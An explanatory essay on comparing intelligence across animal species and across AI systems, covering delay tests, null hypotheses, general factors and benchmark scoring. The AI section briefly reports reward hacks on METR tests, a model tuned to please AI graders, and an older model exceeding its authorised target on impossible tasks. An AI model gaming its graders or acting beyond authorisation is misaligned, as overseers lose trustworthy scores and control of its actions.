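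A similar link appears in animals only very distantly related to apes. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) gave six cuttlefish a choice between an immediate piece of prawn and a live shrimp, which they preferred, after a delay. The researchers raised the delay in steps of 10 seconds. The longest delay each cuttlefish tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds.

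The cuttlefish also learned which of two signals led to food, and then had to relearn this when the signals were switched. Those that had waited longest for the shrimp learned best. Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, later tested ten Eurasian jays on waiting and on five memory and learning tasks, and again the birds that waited longer tended to do better. Six cuttlefish and ten jays are samples small enough that one or two unusual animals can make a large difference.

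Even if the link holds within each species, it can't be used to rank one species against another. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots waited 29 seconds on average and 50 at most, and three species of macaw waited less. Cuttlefish would rank above African greys by this measure, but the two were waiting for different foods in different tests. Cuttlefish also spend most of their time sitting still in camouflage, and predators can see them when they come out to feed. Schnell and colleagues suggest that cuttlefish may have become good at waiting because it lets them make fewer, better feeding trips.

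An animal can also fail to wait for reasons that have little to do with time. Stolla and Keupp (2024), in *The effect of reward value on the performance of long-tailed macaques*, gave macaques a piece of food that they could later exchange for a larger one. The macaques rarely made the exchange, but the researchers suspected that holding delicious food had distracted them. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* reports that two more cuttlefish recruited for its experiment refused to take part, so nobody knows how long they could have waited.

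## What tests on animals show about differences between species

Psychologists have argued since at least 1965 about how to tell whether an animal is unwilling or unable to do a task. In the waiting experiment, the two cuttlefish that refused to take part could not be mistaken for animals that had failed.

Bitterman reported that goldfish, unlike rats, did not get quicker at switching between two choices. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote Bitterman's doubts about this result. The apparatus might have been more demanding for a fish's senses or movements than for a rat's, or the fish might have been less hungry or less attracted by the reward.

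### Varying the conditions

Nobody can make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat, so Bitterman's remedy was to vary hunger. An experimenter tests different groups of fish at several levels of hunger, from slight to strong. If the fish succeed at any level, hunger explains the original failure. If they fail at every level, it probably doesn't, and the experimenter can try varying the size of the reward or the design of the tank.

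Tests on animals can reveal clear differences between species. *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans* (Zentall, 2021) describes an experiment in which monkeys were given a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects, only one of which earned a reward. The first choice in each problem is a guess, but the animal can always get the second right by staying with an object that earned a reward and switching from one that didn't. Monkeys got about 65 per cent of their second choices right in early problems and about 98 per cent after 60 problems. After 78 problems, rats still got only about 75 per cent of their second to tenth choices right.

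Rats rely less on sight than monkeys do, so other experimenters tested them with smells instead of objects. The rats then improved much faster, and their results rivalled the monkeys'. Tests can also mislead when they require movements that a species doesn't normally make. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, point out that ferrets don't use their paws for complicated handling, so a ferret's failure to open a latch is poor evidence about whether it understands latches.

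It can be hard to predict which change to a test will help an animal. Zentall describes pigeons that had to find the odd one out among three coloured keys. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the birds were right only about half the time, by favouring one colour. With five keys, guessing is right only a fifth of the time, but pigeons learned quickly. They also learned very quickly with 25 keys, probably because one odd colour stands out against 24 that match.

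Experimenters also can't test every combination of conditions. Five levels each of hunger, reward, brightness and delay make 625 combinations, and an animal might succeed in only a few of them. Success in any one shows that the animal can do the task, but an animal that fails might still succeed in a combination that wasn't tested.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985, and again in 1987, Macphail proposed the "null hypothesis" that vertebrates other than people do not differ in intelligence. A null hypothesis is a position to hold by default until evidence overturns it. Under this hypothesis, none of these species has a mental mechanism that another lacks (a qualitative difference) or uses a shared mechanism more efficiently, for example by learning faster (a quantitative difference). Macphail made an exception for people because they alone seemed to have a specialised capacity for language.

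The hypothesis is hard to refute because it allows goldfish to do worse than monkeys on any number of tests, as long as contextual variables could explain the gap. If a goldfish fails a test however hungry it is, a defender can blame the reward, and if changing the reward doesn't help, the water temperature. Macphail saw this problem and asked how anyone could conclusively rule out contextual variables when there is no finite list of them.

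Colombo and Scarf reply that some variables are much more plausible explanations than others. Few people would blame a difference between two species on slightly different picture sizes, but an apparatus that prevents an animal from seeing the pictures properly could plausibly explain it. A defender of the hypothesis who blames a particular variable predicts that changing it will shrink the gap. The hypothesis may never be strictly refuted, but it becomes less believable each time such a prediction fails.

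Weak evidence can also be mistaken for support for the hypothesis. An experiment with four pigeons and four crows will often show no statistically significant difference, even if the species do differ. Some papers in a 2021 collection on the hypothesis therefore recommended Bayesian methods. These compare how well the results fit "no difference" with how well they fit a difference of a particular size, so researchers can distinguish evidence that two species are equal from a lack of evidence either way.

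### How pigeons came to match monkeys

Colombo and Scarf's best example is a task called matching-to-sample. A pigeon sees a sample picture, such as a circle, on the middle of three panels. The side panels then show a circle and a vertical line, and the pigeon earns food by pecking the circle. On other trials, the line is the sample and the correct choice.

A pigeon could learn this matching task in at least three ways. It could memorise each complete display, such as "circle, circle, line means peck left". It could learn separate rules, such as "after a circle, peck the circle". Or it could learn to pick whichever picture is the same as the sample. Only the last helps with pictures it has never seen, so experimenters test for a concept of sameness by changing the pictures, for example to red and green patches.

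Chimpanzees easily transfer what they have learned to new pictures. A group of infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85 per cent correct, then stayed at that level in their first 24 trials with new pictures. Most early experiments with pigeons found no such transfer, or found it under doubtful conditions. In one, pigeons that had learned with red and green did fairly well with yellow and blue, but this may be because pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green.

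In one experiment, pigeons' success with new pictures depended on how many times they had to peck the sample before they could choose. Birds that had to peck it once or not at all failed, while those that had to peck it 10 or 20 times succeeded, and the 20-peck group did as well with new pictures as with old ones. When no pecks are required, all three pictures appear together, and the pigeon has no cue that the middle one is special. A bird that has pecked the sample 20 times while it was shown alone is much more likely to compare the other pictures with it.

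Colombo's group then tried 20 pecks and was surprised when its pigeons failed. It had trained them with two pictures, whereas the earlier birds had learned with three. Two pictures make four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, but three make twelve. The group then trained new birds with three pictures, and these birds transferred very well.

| Animal | Responses to the sample | Pictures in training | Transfer to new pictures? |
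|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0 or 1 | 3 | No |
| Pigeon | 20 | 2 | No |
| Pigeon | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Monkey | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The pigeons needed both more pictures and more pecks in training to learn the concept. A researcher who used two pictures and varied only the number of pecks might have tried a hundred pecks and still concluded that pigeons lack the concept.

Under these conditions, pigeons and monkeys both transferred what they had learned to a new colour paired with a new shape, but neither did so with two new shapes. The shared failure is better evidence of similarity than equal success would be, because two species could succeed for different reasons but are less likely to fail on the same test by coincidence.

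A similar change helped pigeons that had learned to peck several pictures in a fixed order. In earlier tests, pigeons saw every possible pair from the list, mixed together, and did no better than chance on pairs from the middle. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden change of task had confused them. They gave four pigeons a single middle pair, four times per session, among ordinary trials with the complete list. All four birds did very well over 16 of these trials. Monkeys still differed in one way, because they took longer to respond to items further down the list, as if going through it in order, and pigeons in the earlier tests did not.

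Honeybees can also learn to match, and they transferred the rule from one sense to another, which Colombo and Scarf say nobody had shown even in monkeys or apes. If success on this test measured general intelligence, the bee would have a claim to rank above the chimpanzee. Colombo and Scarf suspect instead that simple associations explain much of what researchers call concepts, in monkeys as well as in pigeons.

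### Whether the need for adjustment is itself a difference

Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ qualitatively in intelligence, but reject his claim that there are no quantitative differences. They argue that the main difference in intelligence between species is how much an experimenter has to adjust a test before the animals succeed. Monkeys, for example, matched new pictures after simple training, while pigeons did so only after training that required 20 pecks and included a third picture. An animal that succeeds under many conditions is more flexible than one that succeeds only under a few.

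This idea is attractive because it makes contextual variables something to measure instead of a nuisance. It also resembles Legg and Hutter's emphasis on a wide range of environments. But the amount of adjustment a species needs depends on the test the experimenter starts with. People designed most of these tests, and monkeys have eyes and hands much like ours. If the standard test had used smells, rats might have needed no adjustment and monkeys a great deal. A fair count would have to start from a range of conditions that favours no species, which is as hard to define as a neutral set of weights for environments.

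Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, rejects both parts of the null hypothesis. The evidence comes from a task that macaques, carrion crows and people performed under almost identical conditions. A screen shows a set of dots and then, after a short delay, a second set. The subject has to respond if the two sets have the same number of dots and wait if they don't. The size and spacing of the dots vary, so the subject can reliably match the sets only by number.

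The results take the form of a Weber fraction, which is roughly how much two numbers must differ, as a share of the smaller one, before the subject begins to tell them apart. With a Weber fraction of 0.5, for example, 4 is just distinguishable from 6. Lower fractions therefore mean finer judgement:

| Test | Two macaques | Two crows |
|---|---|---|
| Small numbers, dots shown together | 0.36 | 0.49 |
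| Numbers up to 30, dots shown together | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Small numbers, dots shown one by one | 0.31 | 0.59 |

The macaques were more precise in every test. But the crows' Weber fraction nearly tripled between the first two tests, rising by 0.93, even though the same two birds took both. Nieder suggests that this was partly because the wrong answers in the second test were much further from the right one, so the crows did not have to be precise. Changing the test therefore made a much larger difference to the crows' result than the gap between the species in the first test, which was 0.13. Twenty people who saw the dots too briefly to count them had a Weber fraction of 0.55, the same as the macaques. The task may measure something closer to sharp eyesight than to intelligence.

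Nieder's case for a qualitative difference is weaker. Only some primates and birds have learned to match any number on demand, but Nieder notes that nobody has trained rodents to do it.

A better design compares how each species does on two versions of a task. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which animals sorted simple pictures, such as striped ones, into categories. In one version, a single feature decided the category, so it helped to attend to that feature and ignore the rest. In the other, the animals had to combine two features. Monkeys learned the single-feature version faster than the combined one, but pigeons did not. If the pigeons had just been less hungry than the monkeys, they should have done worse on both versions, so hunger can't easily explain why only the monkeys found one version easier.

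This is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis than a gap in scores alone, but it concerns how the two species learn and doesn't by itself rank one above the other. Most contributors to the 2021 collection took a position close to Colombo and Scarf's. They found no mechanism that some vertebrates have and others lack, but they accepted differences in speed or flexibility.

### Reaching around a transparent barrier

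The comparisons described so far involved two or three species. A 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, mentioned earlier in connection with diet, compared 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the study's two tasks, both of which tempt the animal to make a movement that won't get it the food.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at an open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal makes an error if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the side. In the "A-not-B" task, the animal finds food several times under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It makes an error if it still looks under A.

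Great apes did best overall, and absolute brain size predicted a species' score better than brain size relative to body size. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds, none of them from the genus *Corvus*, which includes ravens and crows.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, therefore gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. They followed MacLean's procedure. Each bird had to succeed with the opaque tube in four out of five consecutive trials, and then had ten trials with the transparent one. These are the ten best species after adding the new birds to MacLean's list:

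| Species | Correct | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| **Raven** | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| **Jackdaw** | 97.0% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95.0% | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95.0% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| **New Caledonian crow** | 92.0% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0% | 89.0 |

The gorilla's brain is more than 90 times the size of the jackdaw's, but the jackdaw scored slightly higher. So brain size can't predict scores across birds and mammals together, although larger-brained birds did tend to outscore smaller-brained ones. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* also reports a strong result for a small songbird.

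Adding ravens and jackdaws to the list moved bonobos from fourth place to sixth, although the bonobos' results had not changed. Exact places near the top mean little, because with ten trials per animal, bonobos made only one more error than jackdaws for every five animals tested. Chimpanzees and ravens both reached the maximum score, so a harder test might still separate them. The new scores show that the gap between apes and birds in the original list came largely from which birds it included.

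Some of the low scores may also have had little to do with self-control. Kabadayi and colleagues looked at MacLean's results trial by trial and found that four of the seven bird species, including zebra finches, improved over the trials. These birds may have been learning that they couldn't reach through something transparent. The ravens, crows and jackdaws, which had lived with transparent objects since they were young, did not improve. Kabadayi and colleagues argue that researchers should make sure an animal has experience with transparent objects before using the task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises a similar doubt about parrots, which are among the best animals at waiting for larger rewards.

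The percentages also can't be compared with scores on other tests. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment with *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. From the top of a tower, each *Portia* could see prey at the end of one of two walkways. To reach it, the spider had to climb down and walk away from the prey to the start of the correct walkway, and by then the experimenters had removed the prey from view. With no training, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one, a success rate of 94 per cent, which is the same as the gorillas' score on the cylinder. But spiders choosing at random would have been right half the time, while nobody knows what score a gorilla would get on the cylinder by chance.

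### When the two tasks disagree

Kabadayi and colleagues thought the A-not-B task had serious faults, so they did not use it. Each animal in MacLean's comparison had only one trial. Looking under the middle of the three containers counted as a failure of self-control, although the animals had never found food there and so had no habit to resist. In another experiment, New Caledonian crows did better after being trained to follow human hand movements, which suggests that some animals fail because they lose track of the food.

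The order of species is quite different on the A-not-B test. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed MacLean's results and found that only monkeys and apes chose the correct container more often than chance, while lemurs, their relatives and the birds did not. The reanalysis takes this as evidence that only monkeys and apes can suppress a habitual response. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ravens' perfect record on the cylinder, though no raven took the A-not-B test, and only four of MacLean's seven bird species did.

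Ravens rank level with chimpanzees on the cylinder task, but on the A-not-B task monkeys and apes rank above all the other animals tested. Both tasks were meant to measure the same simple ability, whereas measures of intelligence have to combine results from tasks that differ much more.

### How researchers extract a general factor

The choice of tasks matters less when animals that do well on one task also tend to do well on the others. A general factor summarises this tendency. To look for one, researchers usually test many animals of one species on several tasks and calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks. They then find the weighted total that captures as much of the variation in all the scores as possible, called the first principal component. A task's "loading" is its correlation with this total. If every task has a positive loading, researchers may call the total *g*,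 for general intelligence.

There is always a first component, even when the tasks have nothing in common, so its share of the variation needs careful reading. If there are *k* tasks and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

| Correlation between tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.185 | 46% | 35% | 27% |
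| 0.4 | 60% | 52% | 46% |

*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* mentions a rule of thumb that a general factor should explain more than 30 per cent of the variation. Three unrelated tasks would meet this threshold. To avoid this, some researchers use parallel analysis, which checks whether the factor explains more variation than it would in random data. Others use a stricter form of factor analysis that counts only the variation that tasks share. If every correlation between tasks is 0.185, the shared variation is 18.5 per cent however many tasks there are.

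### General factors within a species

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) collected studies of this kind. In people, *g* typically explains about 40 per cent of the variation in test scores. In mice it usually explains between 30 and 40 per cent. In one experiment, 56 mice took five tests, including finding their way through a maze and telling smells apart, and one component explained 38 per cent of the variation. The figure was 48 per cent in a group of 30 rhesus macaques and 34 per cent in 16 New Zealand robins. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reported a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins tested on 11 tasks. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reported one in pigeons.

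The results for chimpanzees are less consistent. One team gave 106 chimpanzees 15 tasks and found two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from nearly the same set and found a general factor. About half of the variation in this factor appeared to be heritable, and the results were similar when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later. The teams used different statistical methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

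Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between tasks from earlier studies. The average was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, two tasks share only about 3 per cent of their variation, so knowing how well an animal did in a maze would barely help predict its score on a memory test. Poirier and colleagues call this weak support for general intelligence. They also warn that researchers can find factors that don't exist if they use the usual methods without checking the methods' assumptions.

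This average is compatible with many of the larger percentages. Correlations of 0.185 between five tasks are enough to produce a component that explains 35 per cent of the variation (see table), which is typical for mice.

Later work gives a somewhat stronger result. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2024) cites a reanalysis that added to Poirier's data and found a general factor that explained 30 per cent of the variation across 12 kinds of animal. It also found one that explained 19 per cent across four tasks in cleaner fish. A first principal component of four tasks must explain at least 25 per cent, so the figure for the fish must count only shared variation. If the 30 per cent does too, it implies correlations of about 0.3. Other researchers had found no general factor in fish, though Woodley (2023) disputes their analysis. Their three tasks gave three factors of about equal size, and fish that were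 better with numbers tended to do slightly worse on the main factor.

### Ability or willingness

Even a large general factor may not reflect intelligence. A bold, hungry mouse might do better than a timid, well-fed one in every test that offers food in a strange place. The mice's scores would then correlate across tasks, and the analysis would produce a general factor that reflected their willingness to take part.

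Researchers have investigated this most thoroughly in mice. Burkart and colleagues report that the mouse factor did not simply reflect fear, stress, or differences in the senses and movement. Mice with a high *g* tended to explore more, and they were better at working out what a new object meant by excluding the ones they knew. Training the working memory of mice, which is the ability to keep information in mind while using it, raised their *g*. These results are hard to explain by hunger alone.

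There is much less evidence of this sort for other animals. The study of robins measured motivation by how readily a bird sat on an electronic scale to eat a mealworm, but most studies don't measure motivation. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but treats it only as a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the general point in the title of their reply to Burkart and colleagues, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

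### Why a factor within a species does not rank species

Burkart and colleagues use *g* for a factor that describes differences between members of one species and *G* for one that describes differences between species. Either factor can exist without the other.

Suppose three rats score 5, 6 and 7 in a maze and 1, 2 and 3 on a memory test, while three jays score 1, 2 and 3 in the maze and 5, 6 and 7 on the memory test. Within each species, an animal that scores higher on one test scores higher on the other by the same amount, so a single general factor accounts for all the variation. But the rats average 6 in the maze and 2 on the memory test, and the jays average 2 and 6, so neither species is better at both. Across all six animals, those that do well in the maze tend to do badly on the memory test.

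This could easily happen with real animals. Illness or poor food early in life can harm many abilities at once, which would make scores rise and fall together within a species. Differences between species have other causes, such as millions of years of storing seeds, which may improve memory for places without improving anything else. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one agent's abilities are. Researchers have to compare species to find out whether *G* exists.

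### Whether the same species keep doing best

Deaner (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, used published experiments to examine whether some groups of primates do better than others across different kinds of task. Most primates rely on sight and have fairly good control of their hands, so Deaner expected the same procedures to suit most of them. Across nine kinds of task, great apes did better overall than monkeys, gibbons, and the group that includes lemurs.

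In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared primate species using published reports of behaviour instead of tests. They searched about 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools, or extracting hidden food such as nuts and grubs. They counted the reports for 62 species and adjusted the counts because people have watched some species far more than others. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. When Reader and colleagues included diet and group size in the analysis, a single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation. Species that ranked high on this factor also tended to do well in laboratory tests of learning.

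That agreement is the best evidence for a ranking among primates, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Laboratory tests may underrate a monkey that doesn't care about the experimenter's puzzle, which is less of a problem in the wild, where monkeys pursue their own goals. Field observations may underrate a species that has plenty of easy food and so never uses a tool, even if it could learn to when a laboratory test gave it a reason to try. Great apes do well on both measures, so neither weakness is likely to explain their whole advantage.

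Studies that give the same set of tests to several species have found less agreement between tasks. *A Modular Mind?* describes a study that compared long-tailed macaques with olive baboons on physical and social problems. The two species differed in particular areas, and no general factor could explain the pattern. In another study, chimpanzees did about as well as two-year-old children on physical problems but worse on social ones.

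*The lemur baseline* used the same set of tests to compare lemurs with monkeys and apes. Lemurs did as well as the monkeys and better than the apes on tasks about understanding what others see or intend, and all the species did equally well on communication. Lemurs, baboons and macaques all failed to learn a new technique by watching a person. However, the technique involved shaking a tube or pushing a stick into it, which may be too awkward for a lemur's hands, and using a human demonstrator may favour apes, our closest relatives. Long-tailed macaques and some lemurs do learn from their own kind.

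Primates are also a small, closely related group. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as great apes across a wide set of tests, so great apes' advantage over other primates does not extend to every other animal. Ravens and apes last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and the experimenters had to adapt tests designed for hands so that ravens could use their beaks.

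## What capability scores show about AI systems

AI systems seem easier to test than ravens, because researchers don't have to redesign an apparatus for beaks or consider whether the subject is hungry. They write an instruction, called a prompt, and a modern language model will usually attempt the task because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark gives a common-goal score, since the prompt sets the goal and the system earns points only if it pursues that goal in a way the scoring recognises. Interpreting a low score as low ability therefore assumes that the system tried to achieve the goal.

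### When a system pursues something else

Testers know that this assumption can fail. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of office work in which a model has up to 500 steps to produce documents such as spreadsheets and memos. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model has an option to give up if it concludes that a task is impossible, but the prompt includes the instruction "Do not use it to escape difficulty." Testers can't give an animal such as a cuttlefish that instruction, and it works on a model only as far as training has made the model follow such instructions.

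A system may also try hard to earn points without doing the task. The evaluation group METR has people and language models search its test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score in a way the tester did not intend. Human reviewers then correct the scores. An agent that finds such a loophole may still be very able.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, benchmarks with AI graders would overstate how useful the model is, though not necessarily how capable it is.

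How a system pursues a goal can also change from one version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Tested without the safeguards OpenAI adds for public use, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks could have given the older model extra points for this behaviour.

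### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get an AI system to show what it can do. It has the same role as hunger, reward and apparatus in animal tests. A model may fail at a calculation that it could do with a tool for running code, just as a ferret fails to open a latch that requires hands.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group tests a new model. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards it checks whether the model was allowed to write enough text to finish.

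Testing a model with different prompts and scaffolds resembles Bitterman's remedy of testing fish at several levels of hunger. It is much easier with software, because testers can run a thousand copies of a model at once, without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts affecting the results. But they can't try every prompt and scaffold, just as Bitterman couldn't try every tank. So although a success shows that the model can do the task, a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right set-up.

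Testers also have to choose between using the same conditions for every model and adapting them to each one. Artificial Analysis uses the same prompts and conditions for all models in its main index, while METR adapts the scaffold to the model. Identical conditions stop testers from favouring a model by working harder on it, but they may happen to suit one model better than another, as a test with coloured shapes suits a monkey better than a rat.

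Which model ranks first can depend solely on how much it reasons before answering. Developers let users adjust this, and more reasoning costs more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

### Knowing and guessing

Effort is something the tester can set. A model's readiness to answer when it is unsure is harder to control, and it has a large effect on scores. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

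hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort still gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of only 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

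Two hypothetical models with equal knowledge show how this affects a ranking. Each can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions, and its guesses on the other 50 would be right one time in five. The bold model guesses on all 50, and the cautious one declines to answer them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score if a wrong answer loses a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
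| Cautious | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the bold model wins by 10 points. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it loses by 30, and with a penalty of a quarter of a point, the two models tie. If the penalty is *w* points, an agent that wants the highest score should guess only when its chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With no penalty, it should always guess. The bold model may therefore be using the best strategy for one scoring rule while the tester applies another.

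Two real models show a similar effect, although they don't have equal accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 48 per cent. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, and both models got 46. Fable must therefore have given about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions and Argon about two. This is how they would have scored with other penalties:

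| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 47 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 24 | 44 |

Fable ranks first if the penalty for a mistake is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, and Argon ranks first if the penalty is larger. Someone writing a quiz might prefer Fable, and someone checking drug doses might prefer Argon. These preferences don't establish which model has more knowledge. Fable probably knows more, since lucky guesses are unlikely to explain a 20-point gap on questions without multiple-choice answers.

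A model's tendency to guess can change far more than its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63 per cent and a net score of 43 on the same version of the test. By the same formula, the older model would have scored about 21, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from guessing less.

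A model's rate can also change with the questions in the test. Argon's fell from 15 per cent to 4 per cent when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated models, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) points out that a model may answer wrongly because it lacks knowledge or because it is too ready to assert things, and that a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper calls for testers to produce profiles instead of rankings, which could show that one model is more accurate than another but worse at judging its own confidence.

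Declining at the right time also takes some ability, because a model has to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A tester could separate this ability from willingness to guess by using Bitterman's method again, this time varying the announced penalty instead of hunger. If a model can judge how likely its answers are to be right and aims for a high score, it should drop the least likely ones first as the penalty rises. If it drops good and bad answers alike, it probably can't tell them apart. If it drops none, it may be unable to tell them apart or may be ignoring the penalty.

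### Placing models and questions on one scale

A percentage depends on how hard the questions were, so 60 per cent on one benchmark may be a better result than 90 per cent on another. Psychologists who design exams deal with this through item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A common version uses the logistic formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

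A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The number *a* sets how sharply that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. When *a* is 1, the chance is 73 per cent for a model whose ability is 1 above the question's difficulty and 27 per cent for one whose ability is 1 below it.

The method can compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap. Suppose *a* is always 1 and each test has a single difficulty. Model X gets 88 per cent on an easy test and 50 per cent on a medium one. Model Y skips the easy test and gets 73 per cent on the medium one and 27 per cent on a hard one. Their scores on the medium test put Y's ability 1 above X's. The hard test's difficulty is 1 above Y's ability and therefore 2 above X's, so X should get about 12 per cent on it. The easy test's difficulty is 3 below Y's ability,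 so Y should get about 95 per cent on it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this approach in its Capabilities Index, introduced in 2025. The index treats each benchmark much as an exam designer treats one question. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model one capability number. This lets Epoch compare models released years apart, even though early benchmarks are now too easy and recent ones would have been too hard for older models.

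The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty score would not change them. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gap of 10 points therefore corresponds to a definite change in the odds of success on a given benchmark, but a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130.

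The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. If X beats Y on hard mathematics but loses on easy questions about pictures, no pair of abilities can reproduce both results. The calculation will still give each model an ability score, but the scores will be a compromise between the two results that depends on how many mathematics and picture benchmarks Epoch included. Item response theory reduces the tester's control over the weights, since benchmarks with steeper slopes count for more, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

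The formula also doesn't account for unwillingness to answer. If a model's ability is 1 above the difficulty of a test, but it declines every third question regardless of whether it knows the answer, it will score about 49 per cent instead of 73. Item response theory would then estimate its ability as about equal to the test's difficulty, the same as for a weaker model that answered everything.

### Describing what a task demands

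*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) replaces the single dimension with 18. Each has a rubric describing what a question at each level requires, starting from 0 for no demand. The dimensions include several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, the ability to tell what you know from what you don't, and how hard it would be to get the answer by guessing.

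A language model applied the rubrics to questions from 63 tasks, giving each question a profile of demands that does not depend on which systems answer it correctly. The researchers then examined how the success rates of 15 language models fell as each demand rose, and defined a model's ability on a dimension as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose one model reaches level 4 in logical reasoning and level 3 in chemistry, and another has the reverse scores. The first should do better on a hard logic puzzle and the second on an obscure question about solvents, so neither is better at both. Zhou and colleagues found that the demand profiles predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learned to predict it directly from the text, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

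The profiles can also show what a benchmark measures. If a reasoning test also requires a lot of specialised knowledge, a system that reasons well may still score low because it lacks that knowledge. Similarly, a memory test for rats may turn out to measure mostly eyesight.

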